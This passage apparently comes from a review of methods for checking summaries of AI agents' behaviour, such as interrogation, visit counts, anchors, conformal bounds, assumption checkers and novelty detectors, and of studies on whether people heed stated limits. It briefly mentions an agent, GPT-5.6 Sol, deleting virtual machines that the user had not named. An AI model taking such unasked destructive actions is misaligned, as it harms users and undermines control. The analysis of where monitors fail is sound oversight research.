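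No manual can pass the check when the system's behaviour depends on something the supervisor cannot see. Without a low-battery light, for example, even a supervisor with a perfect diagram could not predict what "start" will do next. Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, attributes most of the surprises reported with automated systems to designs of this kind. He and his colleagues wrote plausible mental models for the autopilots of three airliners, the MD-88, the A320 and the 737, and used a program to search for differences between these models and the real systems. In each case the search found exactly the scenarios behind the reported surprises. The autopilots' behaviour depended on changes that the pilots could not see, so the remedy was to change the autopilot or its display.

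Rushby also suggests a second round of testing on a model from which a program has removed the rare conditions that pilots tend to forget. A designer would then know whether the system is still safe to operate with the knowledge that experienced pilots retain.

### Why a trained agent cannot take the test

These methods need a complete diagram of the machine and a stated task. An agent controlled by a neural network comes with neither.

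The network outputs an action for any state it is given, but it contains no list of the states that can arise or of what follows each action. Researchers could compile such a list for a robot on a small grid by trying every square, but most agents have far too many states for that. Koul and colleagues extracted from recurrent networks finite-state machines, which list states and the transitions between them. Their tables contained only recorded transitions, so testing a summary against one of these machines would mostly compare it with another recording.

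In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) try to derive such diagrams for language-model agents with standard controller designs. Their method uses abstraction, so a test against one of their models would check one simplified account against another.

A coding agent's task is just as hard to specify. A pilot's task can be written down as a few groups of states, but people give coding agents open-ended work and often learn which distinctions mattered only when something goes wrong. The user who allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines probably did not think to check whether it would delete only the machines they had named.

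### Questioning the agent

If nobody can read a simplified model directly out of an agent, a program can try to infer one by experiment. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) calls this interrogation, though the agent does not have to describe itself. The program puts the agent in a chosen state in a simulator, gives it a sequence of actions, and records how many it completes and what state it ends in.

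The aim is to build a symbolic model, which uses predicates that the user supplies to list what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. For example, loading a parcel requires the truck and the parcel to be in the same place, and afterwards the parcel is in the truck.

An action may require a predicate to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The action may then make the predicate true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Two of these nine combinations are redundant because the action sets the predicate to a value it must already have. That leaves seven combinations for each predicate in each action, so even with only five predicates and two actions, there are 7¹⁰ possible models, or about 282 million.

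The program avoids testing them one by one by settling a single entry at a time:

1. It picks an entry, such as whether loading changes "the parcel is at the depot", and makes one candidate model for each of the three possible answers.
2. It takes two of the candidates and uses planning software to find a starting state and a sequence of actions for which they predict different outcomes.
3. It has the agent carry out the sequence in the simulator.
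4. It discards any candidate whose prediction was wrong, and with it every larger model that contains the same mistake.

Suppose one candidate predicts that a loaded parcel is still at the depot and the other predicts that it is not. The program puts the truck and the parcel at the depot and tells the agent to load. If the parcel is then no longer at the depot, this result rules out the first candidate.

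Sometimes the agent cannot complete the sequence, and the result does not show which candidate is wrong. The program then looks for a state in which the agent can perform the failed action and changes one predicate at a time to find which condition was missing.

The procedure would help with the warehouse robot's closed door. A candidate that requires the door to be open and one that does not would make different predictions about a closed door, so the program would send the robot to a closed door. Frost and colleagues needed a separate steering program to get their agent into unfamiliar rooms, but here the difference between the candidates' predictions determines where the agent should go.

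Verma and colleagues tested the method on ten standard planning problems. The number of questions ranged from 17, for a problem with five predicates and three actions, to 535, for one with 100 predicates and ten actions. The larger problem has 2,000 entries to settle, so many of the answers must have settled more than one. They also prove that the procedure always ends with models that behave exactly like the agent, provided that the user's vocabulary can express such a model. The test agents met that condition easily because they were running hidden models of the same type.

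### From keystrokes to capabilities

A correct list of an agent's basic actions can still be of little use to a user. In a video game the basic actions are keystrokes, and what the agent can achieve with them depends on how it plans. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, therefore describe what an agent can bring about. Their program takes recordings of the agent carrying out random tasks and translates them into the user's predicates. It treats each change in the recordings as a possible capability. To complete the description, it gives the agent pairs of states and checks whether the agent can get from the first to the second.

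In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, one result is that a player standing next to a living monster can reach a state in which the monster is defeated.

The researchers recruited 108 people online and split them into two equal groups. One group read descriptions of the agent's keystrokes, and the other read descriptions of six capabilities. Everyone then answered the same five questions, each time choosing which of five sequences would lead from a starting picture of the game to a final one. The researchers discarded 23 responses and analysed 41 from the keystroke group and 43 from the capability group, which leaves one unaccounted for. The capability group was significantly faster on all five questions and gave more correct answers.

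The comparison favoured the capabilities, because working out a route in keystrokes takes many small steps and almost any accurate higher-level description would probably have saved time. Comparing them with a policy graph or a set of clips would have been more informative. The participants also had to work out how to reach a given result, whereas an overseer often has to predict what an agent will do when nobody has specified the result. The agents in the experiments used either hand-written rules or a standard search algorithm, so none had learned its behaviour.

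### Chance, change and language models

The first versions of the method assumed that an action always has the same result in the same state. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extended it to agents whose actions can have different results in the same state. In the paper's example, a café robot that tries to pick up an item succeeds 70% of the time, runs out of charge 20% of the time, and otherwise changes nothing.

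Their program first learns which outcomes are possible and then estimates their probabilities by counting. It has the agent carry out each set of instructions five times. Five attempts would miss an outcome with a 10% probability 59% of the time, although the same capability usually comes up in several questions. The researchers compared the program with GLIB, an earlier method that explores by choosing goals for the agent. On four simulated agents, the new program needed at most 4% as many samples to match the best accuracy of one version of GLIB. It learned from problems with at most seven objects, and its models remained accurate on larger problems.

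Overseers can also question an agent to update their model of it after it changes. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, give the example of a planetary rover that could collect rock samples with its battery half full, but needs a full battery after a software update. Mission planners who don't know this will schedule samples that the rover cannot collect.

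Recordings of the updated rover may not reveal that it can no longer collect a rock at half charge. They would show only that it never does so, and it might have other reasons not to. Lost abilities are harder to detect than new ones, which show up when the agent uses them. The program therefore puts the rover in a half-charged state and tells it to collect a sample. If the agent always takes the shortest route to a goal, an unexpectedly long route also suggests that it has lost an ability. The program starts from the old model and concentrates on the entries that may have changed, so the work it does grows with the size of the change. The method assumes that the old predicates are still adequate, so it would not help if the update made the rover sensitive to something they could not express, such as dust on its solar panels.

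The most recent work includes agents built on language models and on models that also process images. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that keeps two models of what the agent can do. The pessimistic model makes predictions only for abstract states in which the program has already observed the agent. The optimistic model extends each observed pattern to every state that has not contradicted it. If the warehouse robot has reached the dock through open doors and has never encountered a closed one, the optimistic model predicts that it will get through a closed door too, while the pessimistic model makes no prediction. The program looks for instructions that lead to states where the two models differ substantially, runs the agent on those instructions and updates both models.

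This method treats missing data more carefully than most policy graphs do. When time runs out or the questions stop producing anything new, the program returns the pessimistic model. The method also allows conditions with "or". For example, a cleaning robot might be able to clean a room if it has a vacuum cleaner and is either charged or already at the charger. Bramblett and colleagues report that the method revealed surprising gaps in what their agents could do.

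In principle, a model learned in this way could supply the machine diagram that Heymann and Degani's test requires. An engineer could then state a task, merge the states that the task never requires the overseer to tell apart, and give the overseer the result as a manual. But any mistake in the learned model would carry over into the manual, and the test would not detect it.

### Questions the program cannot ask

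Questioning can reach states that no recording contains, an advantage over any summary made from passive observation. But the program chooses its questions by comparing candidate models, and these can differ only on predicates that someone has supplied.

If nobody gives the program a predicate for the warehouse door, all its candidates treat open and closed doors as the same state, so none of them can lead it to test a closed one. If the simulator closes the door 1% of the time, the method for uncertain outcomes will produce the same misleading 99% as the policy graph.

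The mathematical guarantees do not cover this case. Verma, Karia and Srivastava guarantee that the model includes every possible outcome if the program has all the predicates needed to describe the agent's behaviour. The work on capabilities requires that the agent can move between any two concrete states that the vocabulary treats as one. In the *Zelda* game, no predicate records which way the player is facing, which is harmless because the player can turn around. The warehouse robot cannot open a door, so a vocabulary that treats open and closed doors as the same violates this condition. An overseer who doesn't know that the door matters cannot tell that the guarantee does not apply.

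The check also depends on what the simulator can do. In CoinRun, a predicate for the coin's position would let the program distinguish "it collects the coin" from "it runs to the right" only if the simulator can put the coin somewhere else. Bramblett and colleagues' method needs a simulator that can return to any state it has already visited. This is easy with a game, but much harder with an agent that sends emails to real people or works on a company's live systems. Verma, Karia and Srivastava list the need for a simulator as a limitation and leave open when it would be safe to question an agent in the real world.

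A further difficulty is that a language-model agent's behaviour can depend on what has already happened in a session, whereas in Bramblett and colleagues' definition it depends only on the state of the environment and the goal the agent receives. In Menon and colleagues' trading simulation, for example, Qwen3-235B went wrong only after taking over a session that had already drifted. A program that always questioned it in fresh sessions would have missed this.

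## Summaries that state where they stop being valid

No check covers every situation, so an overseer also needs to know which of a summary's predictions are supported by evidence. Bramblett and colleagues' pessimistic model shows this by making no prediction for abstract states that the program has never observed. The maker of a policy graph could do something similar with almost no extra work, because the program that draws the graph has already counted the visits to each node.

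### Visit counts and the answer "unknown"

In a graph with visit counts, each node carries its number of recorded visits, and anything below a chosen minimum returns "unknown". A reader can turn a count into a bound on the error. Suppose the agent visited an abstract state n times and the summary's prediction was right every time. If the true error rate there is p, such a run has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

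95% upper bound on the error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 visits with no mismatch, the upper bound on the mismatch rate is 14%, and after 300 it is 1%. After a single visit it is 95%, so a "100%" label on an edge of the graph gives the reader almost no information if it is based on one step.

The formula assumes that visits are independent, but 300 consecutive steps of one run provide far less evidence than 300 separate visits. Each bound can also fail one time in 20. In a graph with 63 nodes, like the one Boggess and colleagues made for their rescue robots, about three nodes could have error rates above their bounds.

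The bound holds only while conditions stay the same. If the warehouse robot had completed 500 carrying steps during the day without a failure, the bound would be 0.6%, but it would not apply to the night shift.

A low count is also only one reason to distrust a node, and different faults can look alike to a reader. *StructRL* (Nowak, 2026) describes a training method that builds a graph from an agent's experience and uses it to guide further learning. The method adds an edge only after the agent has made that transition, and it plans only with actions the agent has tried a minimum number of times. Where those edges and actions provide no route to the goal, the policy is undefined.

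The first fault is missing data. An edge may be absent because the agent never tried the action, and in Nowak's words "unknown is not impossible". The second is an invalid abstraction, which merges states where the same action leads to different results. Recording more data can fix only the first fault.

Nowak demonstrates the second fault with a puzzle in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. When the abstract states left out the direction the agent was facing, the graph's policy never reached the goal. Along the best route, 39% of the merged groups contained states that needed conflicting actions.

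Overseers can detect part of this fault from recorded transitions. For each abstract state and action, Nowak takes the share of transitions that went to the most common next state, then averages these shares. If actions have fixed results, an average below 1 proves that the grouping merges states it should keep apart. In a maze with continuous movement, where each abstract state was a square of floor, the average was 0.59. An average of 1 doesn't prove that the grouping is correct, because unobserved transitions might still lead to different next states.

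When outcomes are partly random, a low average is also ambiguous. The warehouse robot's carrying group would score 0.99 whether the cause was randomly dropped parcels or a missing feature.

A summary that leaves some states uncovered can be better than one that covers them all. The neural network that learned from Nowak's graph gives an action in every state, but in states the graph did not cover, its actions did worse than random ones.

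*Intention-aware policy graphs* gives users a way to check whether an account of the agent's purpose still applies, which counts don't measure. Users can find the regions of the graph where the agent's behaviour fits none of the goals proposed so far, and then propose another.

### Rules that carry their own conditions

A rule can include the conditions under which it applies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, developed such rules for classifiers. An anchor is a set of conditions that almost guarantees the classifier's answer, whatever the rest of the input contains. For the film review "This movie is not bad", which the classifier labels "positive", the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". If either word is missing, the anchor gives no prediction.

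Two numbers describe an anchor A for an input x:

precision = the probability that f(z) = f(x), given that A holds for z

coverage = the probability that A holds for z

Here f is the classifier and z is a variation on x that a program generates, for example by replacing some of the words. The search starts with an empty rule, which covers everything, and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the ten most precise candidates at each stage and returns the one with the widest coverage among those that reach a precision of 95%. Precision gradually rises during the search while coverage falls, according to *MAnchors* (2025), a faster version of the method.

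The stated conditions depend on which variations the program tries. Suppose the same search had to explain why the warehouse robot reaches the dock. If the door is closed in half the variations, "carrying a parcel" has a precision of only 50%, and the search would add "the door is open". If the variations come from the daytime record, "carrying a parcel" already has a precision of 99%, so the search stops there. The reader would then have a high-scoring rule whose explicit conditions omit the door. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that finding suitable variations remains a challenge in some domains.

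A study tested anchors on 26 students who had studied machine learning. In one task, the students predicted whether a classifier would put a person's income above $50,000, and could answer "I don't know". About half the students saw anchors, and the rest saw explanations from LIME, which gives each feature a positive or negative weight. The table converts the published percentages into answers per 100 questions.

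| Explanations seen | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 36 | 20 |
| One from LIME | 61 | 28 | 11 |
| One anchor | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| Two from LIME | 71 | 8 | 21 |
| Two anchors | 54 | 8 | 38 |

Seeing one anchor eliminated students' wrong answers and left the number of right ones almost unchanged, as an explanation with clear limits should. But after a second explanation, students with LIME made no more mistakes than students with anchors and got more answers right. Anchors did better in a task about predicted reoffending, where students gave about 2 wrong answers per 100 after two anchors and about 17 after two LIME explanations. With so few students, the size of these differences is uncertain.

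Anchors have limited coverage. In simulations on three datasets, a typical anchor applied to between 1% and 29% of new cases. Near the boundary between two answers, almost any change to the input alters the result, so an anchor may need many conditions. One income prediction needed an anchor with nine. Two anchors with opposite answers can also apply to the same case, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user when this happens.

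### Rule banks for agents

Researchers have since written conditional rules for agents that act over many steps. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained eight networks on each of two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm. A program divided each measurement into four ranges, giving 256 possible conditions for the pole and 4,096 for the arm. It then turned each network's recorded steps into rules with a condition, an action and a confidence score. A controller that uses these rules needs a fallback for blind spots, the conditions that no rule matches.

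The blind spots were large. Together, the eight networks encountered 193 of the 256 conditions for the pole but only 608 of the 4,096 for the arm. One network's rules covered about 35% of those 608, or roughly 5% of all the arm's conditions. Some of the remaining conditions may be physically impossible. A developer who measured coverage along the agent's own path would get a higher figure, because an agent mostly revisits conditions it already has rules for.

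Coverage is also a poor guide to correctness. Liu found that the rule sets of any two networks overlapped substantially, scoring 0.56 where 1 means identical sets. Yet on new states the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, no better than chance. An overseer who has learned one agent's rules should therefore not expect them to hold for another agent with the same training.

Even the confidence scores depended on conditions. In training, the networks picked actions at random in proportion to their probabilities, but in use they always took the most probable one. When Liu computed the arm's rules from training steps, a controller that followed the most confident matching rule did worse than one that chose among the matching rules at random. When Liu recomputed the rules from the networks' behaviour in use, the controller that followed the most confident rule did better.

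*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) gives each rule an activation rate, which is how often the rule applies in the recordings divided by how often the agent took the action in question. A low rate means that the rule accounts for little of the behaviour. Like a visit count, the rate describes the recordings and could change on a night shift.

### Error bars on an explanation

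A summary can also come with a margin of error. LIME needs one because it draws random variations on an input and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's answers, so two runs can rank the features differently. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, model the classifier's answer to a variation z as:

answer = φ · z + ε

The weights φ are the explanation, and ε is the part of the answer that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. Each weight comes with a credible interval, a range that contains the weight with a stated probability if the model is right. In an example about a criminal defendant, the intervals overlapped after 100 variations, so no feature was clearly the most important. After 2,000 variations, the defendant's sex was clearly the most important feature. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many variations.

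Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of variations grows without limit, the intervals shrink to zero, while the uncertainty in ε approaches the error of the weighted sum. A narrow interval therefore means that the program drew enough variations, but not that a weighted sum suits the classifier.

Like Topin and Veloso's formula, a weighted sum can assign zero to features that matter only in combination. The intervals around those zeros could be arbitrarily narrow, and the reader could notice the problem only from a large ε. The method also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve that widens with distance from the original input, so it helps little with distant inputs.

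Conformal prediction can bound a forecast's error without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Suppose a summary forecasts how long the robot will take to reach the dock. Someone compares 99 forecasts with the actual times, ranks the errors by size and finds that the 95th smallest is 12 seconds. If the next delivery comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it will be within 12 seconds at least 95% of the time, however crude the forecast.

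Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, apply the idea to the regions of a picture that explain a classifier's label. For each picture in a calibration set, their program finds how much of the least important material it can blank out before the label changes. It then sets a threshold for new pictures, so that the region it keeps preserves the label with a probability the user chooses. An explainer that scored the pixels at random could still meet the guarantee, but only by keeping nearly the whole picture, so a user would be able to see that the explanation was useless.

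The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the new cases and the calibration cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. The warehouse's day and night deliveries are not exchangeable. Even within known conditions, the 95% is an average. If 2% of daytime deliveries met a closed door and all of them fell outside the 12 seconds, the guarantee could still hold.

### Checking assumptions while the agent runs

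A summary's counts, conditions and error bars date from when someone made it, but a monitor can later test whether the conditions still hold. In *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich argue that supervisors often rely on what a system reports, so the system has to assess how well its own models match the world.

Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, use a procedure called assumption-alignment tracking. In their main example, a simulated robot has to find its charger in a maze within a time limit:

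1. The designers list what the robot's software assumes. The mapping software assumes that nothing else in the camera image is the robot's shade of blue, for example, and the steering software assumes that the robot moves straight.
2. For each assumption, they write a checker that reports at every step whether it holds.
3. The robot forecasts its arrival time as if every assumption held. It allows four seconds for each straight section of its route, plus 1.2 times the length divided by its top speed.
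4. It finds the 15 moments in earlier runs that had the most similar patterns of violations, and scales the forecast by how far those runs overran.

With five sections and 60 metres to go at six metres a second, the basic forecast is 5 × 4 + 1.2 × 60/6 = 32 seconds. If the similar moments came from runs that took three times as long as forecast, the robot triples its forecast to 96 seconds.

Runs with more violations took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. The researchers used the earlier runs from two mazes and tested the method in the other two. Early in a run, the checkers separated successes from failures better than the robot's progress did. The test mazes were new, but the faults, such as camera noise and a wheel that pulls to one side, were of the same kinds and severity as before.

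The robot's behaviour needed about 1,100 lines of code, and its self-assessment needed more than 2,700. Gautam and colleagues left one assumption unchecked, that the camera was in the right place, because a checker for it was too difficult to write.

In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (2023), Cao, Gautam and colleagues changed the conditions partway through a run, in simulations and with a real robot arm that arranges blocks. They compared the assumption checkers with progress checkers, which measure what the robot has achieved so far.

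| Situation | Forecast from assumption checkers | Forecast from progress checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Camera noise appears, at a level found in earlier runs | Falls at once | Falls slowly |
| A wheel is damaged more badly than in any earlier run | Stays high for a long time | Stays high for a long time |
| A person moves each block before the arm can grasp it | Stays high | Falls within about 40 seconds |
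| New walls appear in a maze | Dips, recovers, and falls again late | Falls once collisions mount up |

The assumption checkers failed for a different reason each time. They detected the damaged wheel, but no earlier run was similar enough to show what would happen next. With the blocks, the checker for moving objects malfunctioned. In the maze, nobody had written a checker for hitting walls. Progress checkers do not need a list of causes, so they can catch failures the designers did not foresee, but only after the robot has begun to fail.

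Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, doubt that designers can capture and validate every assumption behind a sophisticated agent, since the number can be "staggeringly large". They propose that the agent should also examine its own decision-making model and report how confident it is in that model. For the cars in San Francisco, one assumption worth tracking would have been that remote staff answer requests promptly, though this is much easier to identify after the blackout than before.

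The damaged wheel example suggests another safeguard, which is to check the forecast itself. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) estimate whether the first forecast is right, partly from the average distance between the present moment and its nearest neighbours in earlier runs. If even those neighbours are far away, the robot has little basis for a forecast.

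### Sixty-seven alarms

A novelty detector is a program that usually works by comparing current observations with past ones and raising an alarm when they differ too much. It doesn't need a list of assumptions or any knowledge of whether the agent is succeeding. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, report encouraging results for a monitor of this type that uses only a model's inputs. On texts about climate change, its readings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's later error, up to six years ahead. Letting the model abstain when the monitor gave a warning cut errors by 28%.

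Individual alarms are harder to trust, because novel situations are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 situations are novel, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

right alarms = 0.90 × 20 = 18

false alarms = 0.05 × 980 = 49

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are correct, and two novel situations go unflagged. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave about 28 alarms, 18 of them correct, but a stricter detector usually misses more novel situations too. Some correct alarms also won't help the overseer, because the summary's forecast may still be good in a novel situation, such as when a parcel comes in a new colour.

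The same detector's alarms are right much more often when there has been a lasting change in conditions. If 500 of 1,000 situations are novel, as on the night shift, 450 of its 475 alarms are right. The share of situations that trigger an alarm rises from about 7% to 48%, so an overseer could learn more from the alarm rate over an hour than from any single alarm. The rate can reveal a lasting change such as a new shift, but a single dangerous situation would hardly affect it.

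### A feature the vocabulary lacks

All these devices can fail together if the summary's vocabulary has no word for the feature that changed. Suppose no predicate describes doors, and the robot reached the dock on all 500 recorded carrying steps because every door was open. The table shows the results when the robot encounters its first closed door.

| Method | Result at the closed door |
|---|---|
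| Visit count | 500 earlier visits, error bound 0.6% |
| Anchor | "Carrying a parcel" applies, with a precision of 100% |
| Credible interval | The same as at an open door |
| Conformal range | The same as at an open door |
| Assumption checkers | No violation, because nobody wrote a checker for doors |
| Novelty detector that reads only the predicates | Familiar |

A check that relies on an abstraction cannot detect differences the abstraction leaves out. Every entry is reassuring, but the methods agree only because they all treat the closed door as another carrying step.

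Shakhovska and colleagues prove a related limit for models in general. Take a model with score s(x) and build a second one with the score:

s′(x) = s(x) + W × v(x)

The feature v is zero throughout the known conditions, so the two models give the same answer to every known input. Any test that uses only the inputs, the right answers and the models' outputs in those conditions must give both models the same result, whether it measures accuracy, calibration or conformal coverage. When v is 1 in new conditions, the models' scores differ by W, and one model can fail where the other succeeds. If v is nonzero only very rarely in the known conditions, the tests still give the two models nearly the same results. In a numerical check with a nearly dormant feature, coverage differed by less than 0.005, while a measure of how the two models used their inputs differed by about 0.4.

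The proof shows that such pairs exist, but Shakhovska and colleagues do not claim that they are common. They conclude that certifying a model against this kind of failure requires access to its inner workings. People who use a model through a company's interface do not have that access.

The warehouse robot drives forward whether the door is open or closed, so inspecting its network may reveal nothing about doors. Inspection would help if the agent's choice depended on the missing feature.

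One remedy is to run the novelty detector on the raw observations instead of the predicates. An image of a closed door differs from every recorded image, even if the summary has no predicate for doors. But images taken at night differ in lighting, so the detector may raise as many alarms for lighting as for doors. This remedy also fails if the robot's sensors do not register the door.

The other remedy is to compare predictions with outcomes, as the progress checkers do, which lets an overseer detect a problem without knowing its cause. Suppose the graph gives each carrying step a 99% chance of reaching the dock, and the overseer stops the robot whenever at least three of its last ten carrying steps have failed. If the graph is right, any given ten steps have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of triggering a stop. On the night shift, when half the steps fail, the chance is about 95%.

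A person still has to find the cause. Nowak tested a program that switches to a finer grouping of states when outcomes are inconsistent, but someone had defined that grouping in advance. Comparing outcomes also means waiting for failures. That is tolerable when a parcel arrives late, but overseers using this method would have discovered GPT-5.6 Sol's clean-up of the wrong virtual machines only after it had run.

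## Whether people heed stated limits

A stated limit protects an overseer only if the overseer takes it into account. In the 2024 study of misread explanations, people gave definite answers to at least half of the questions that an explanation left open. Three of the same researchers, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, looked for a remedy in *Explanation Navigator* (2026). They interviewed nine people to find out how such mistakes arise, then ran an online experiment with 316.

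### How an explanation leaks

The nine people had all applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning. They looked at the case of Alex, an applicant for a higher credit limit, to whom a neural network had given a score of 31. They saw three explanations of the score, one at a time:

- a chart of feature importance, showing how much each fact about Alex had raised or lowered his score
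- a counterfactual, giving the smallest changes that would have produced a better result
- a set of curves, showing how his score would change if one fact changed and the rest stayed the same

For each explanation, they answered four questions: which facts mattered most, whether a certain fact had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if its value increased, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation contains the information needed to answer all four questions.

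People generally read explanations correctly, but they rarely noticed when an explanation didn't contain the answer, and made up a rule for getting one. All nine people judged how important a fact was by the steepness or shape of its curve. But if someone's payment record is about average, it may explain little of the difference between their score and the average score, however steep the curve is. Seven people assumed that the facts in the counterfactual were the most important.

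Xuan and colleagues call these "leaky explanations", after the leaky abstractions of software engineering. An explanation leaks when readers can't tell whether a conclusion is valid without knowing details the explanation hides, such as how it was produced. Whether it leaks also depends on the question. The curves are enough to answer what would happen if Alex paid on time more often, but they leak when the question is what mattered most. The warehouse robot's graph leaks for questions about closed doors, because the answer depends on how often the recordings included one.

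More information did not reliably help. The participants next saw all three explanations side by side. Together these answered every question, but people tended to stick with a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One person used the curves to rank the facts, saw that the importance chart seemed to agree, and concluded that the curves could be read that way. A chatbot then gave people a suitable explanation for each question they asked, but some still kept their original misreading. Nine interviews can show how people reason, but they are too few to show how common each mistake is.

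### Stating the limit and answering the question

The researchers concluded that people need to learn why their first reading was wrong. They built a second chatbot, which compares each question with a prepared list of what the explanation on the screen can and cannot support. If the explanation doesn't answer the question, the chatbot says why and shows an explanation that does.

In the online experiment, each participant saw either importance charts or curves. A third had only that explanation and a short note about it. Another third also used a restricted chatbot that stated limits but offered no further explanation, and the rest used the full version. Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Four of the ten could be answered from the explanation, and the right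 answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | Explanation alone | Limits stated | Limits stated and question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions recognised, importance chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised, curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Most questions had three or four possible answers, so people given only the explanation did about as well as random guessing on the importance chart and worse on the curves.

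With the importance chart, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 67.6% to 79.2% with limits stated and to 80.4% with the full chatbot. With the curves, the full chatbot raised it by 13.4 percentage points. These gains suggest that the chatbots did not simply teach people to answer "cannot tell" more often, which should have lowered accuracy on these questions. That explanation is harder to rule out for people who saw the curves and were told only the limits, because the paper reports no significant gain for them. Some of the published totals fail to match their parts by about five points, but the differences in the table are at least three times as large.

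The chatbot groups may also have done better because they had more time with the charts, averaging 15.7 and 16.2 minutes compared with 10.1 for people with the explanation alone. Time cannot explain why the full chatbot group did better than the restricted one, since their averages differed by only half a minute. But no group spent the same time with an ordinary chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over the explanation alone came from stating the limits.

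The test also resembled the practice, because it covered the kinds of question people had been free to ask the chatbot, and 77.5% of the questions they asked it were outside the explanation's scope. Some may have learned that curves don't rank facts without becoming more alert to the limits of explanations in general. The instructions told everyone to judge whether the chart gave enough information, and each question included an option to say it didn't. An overseer at work usually has neither reminder. Even with these reminders and the full chatbot, people failed to recognise 34% to 39% of the unanswerable questions.

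The experiment used explanations of single credit scores, so it did not test whether people would heed stated limits on a description of an agent. For the warehouse graph, the equivalent of the full chatbot would be a note that closed doors were rare in the recordings, followed by a clip of the robot at a closed door. To provide that clip, someone would first have to test the robot at a closed door.

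When the chatbot told people the importance chart's limits without offering an alternative, they also rated the chart as less detailed, although the chart was the same. A developer who relies on satisfaction ratings would have a reason to leave the limits out.

### A warning before use

A general warning in advance did less. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in Britain rate an AI's predictions about 15 pictures of skin lesions. One group's introduction showed that slight rotation, blurring or changes in brightness could greatly alter a prediction. The researchers then compared participants' trust in the predictions with the AI's performance on the cases those participants had seen.

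The warned group differed from the group with the least information in some analyses, but not consistently. On average, the type of introduction explained about 3% of the variation in how closely trust matched performance, while the set of cases a person saw explained about 31%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encounter matter more than what they learn beforehand.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the cases. The AI performed better on some sets than on others, so the gap between trust and performance would have varied by set even if everyone had given identical ratings. The cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings, and the introduction explained another 5.4%. Participants never saw the correct diagnoses, which may be why their judgement did not improve over the 15 cases.

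The specific limit stated by Xuan and colleagues' chatbot may have worked better than a general warning because it came just when a person had asked about it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Failures simple enough to learn

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how complicated a limit can be before people stop using it correctly. Participants played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Players had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

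Marvin's failures followed a hidden rule, such as being wrong about every small circle. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and only later realised that colour made no difference. Players generally improved with practice. They earned less when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles", and usually also when the objects had more features.

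To improve, players also needed the rule to separate Marvin's failures from its successes fairly cleanly. They still improved when Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, provided it never failed on the others. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share of players choosing the best action stayed close to 50%.

Part of that last result may be due to the payments. Accepting a judgement about an object outside the rule was then worth, on average:

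0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent

Knowing the rule was worth 4 cents when Marvin never failed outside it, so players had much less to gain from learning the noisier rule. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players, so the results are probably better than an ordinary group would achieve.

Someone who reads a limit doesn't have to discover it, but still has to remember it and recognise when it applies. "Do not rely on this graph when the door is closed" should be easy to use. The nine-condition anchor from the income task would be much harder. Cutting it to two conditions may not help, because a shortened rule will often miss some failures, and players learned least from that kind of rule. Bansal and colleagues suggest choosing an AI system whose failures people can predict, even if it is slightly less accurate.

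### Telling users where a system fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), 225 participants were asked to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers with short descriptions of the AI's failures.

The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another. When a difficult item appeared, people in the third condition saw a line such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

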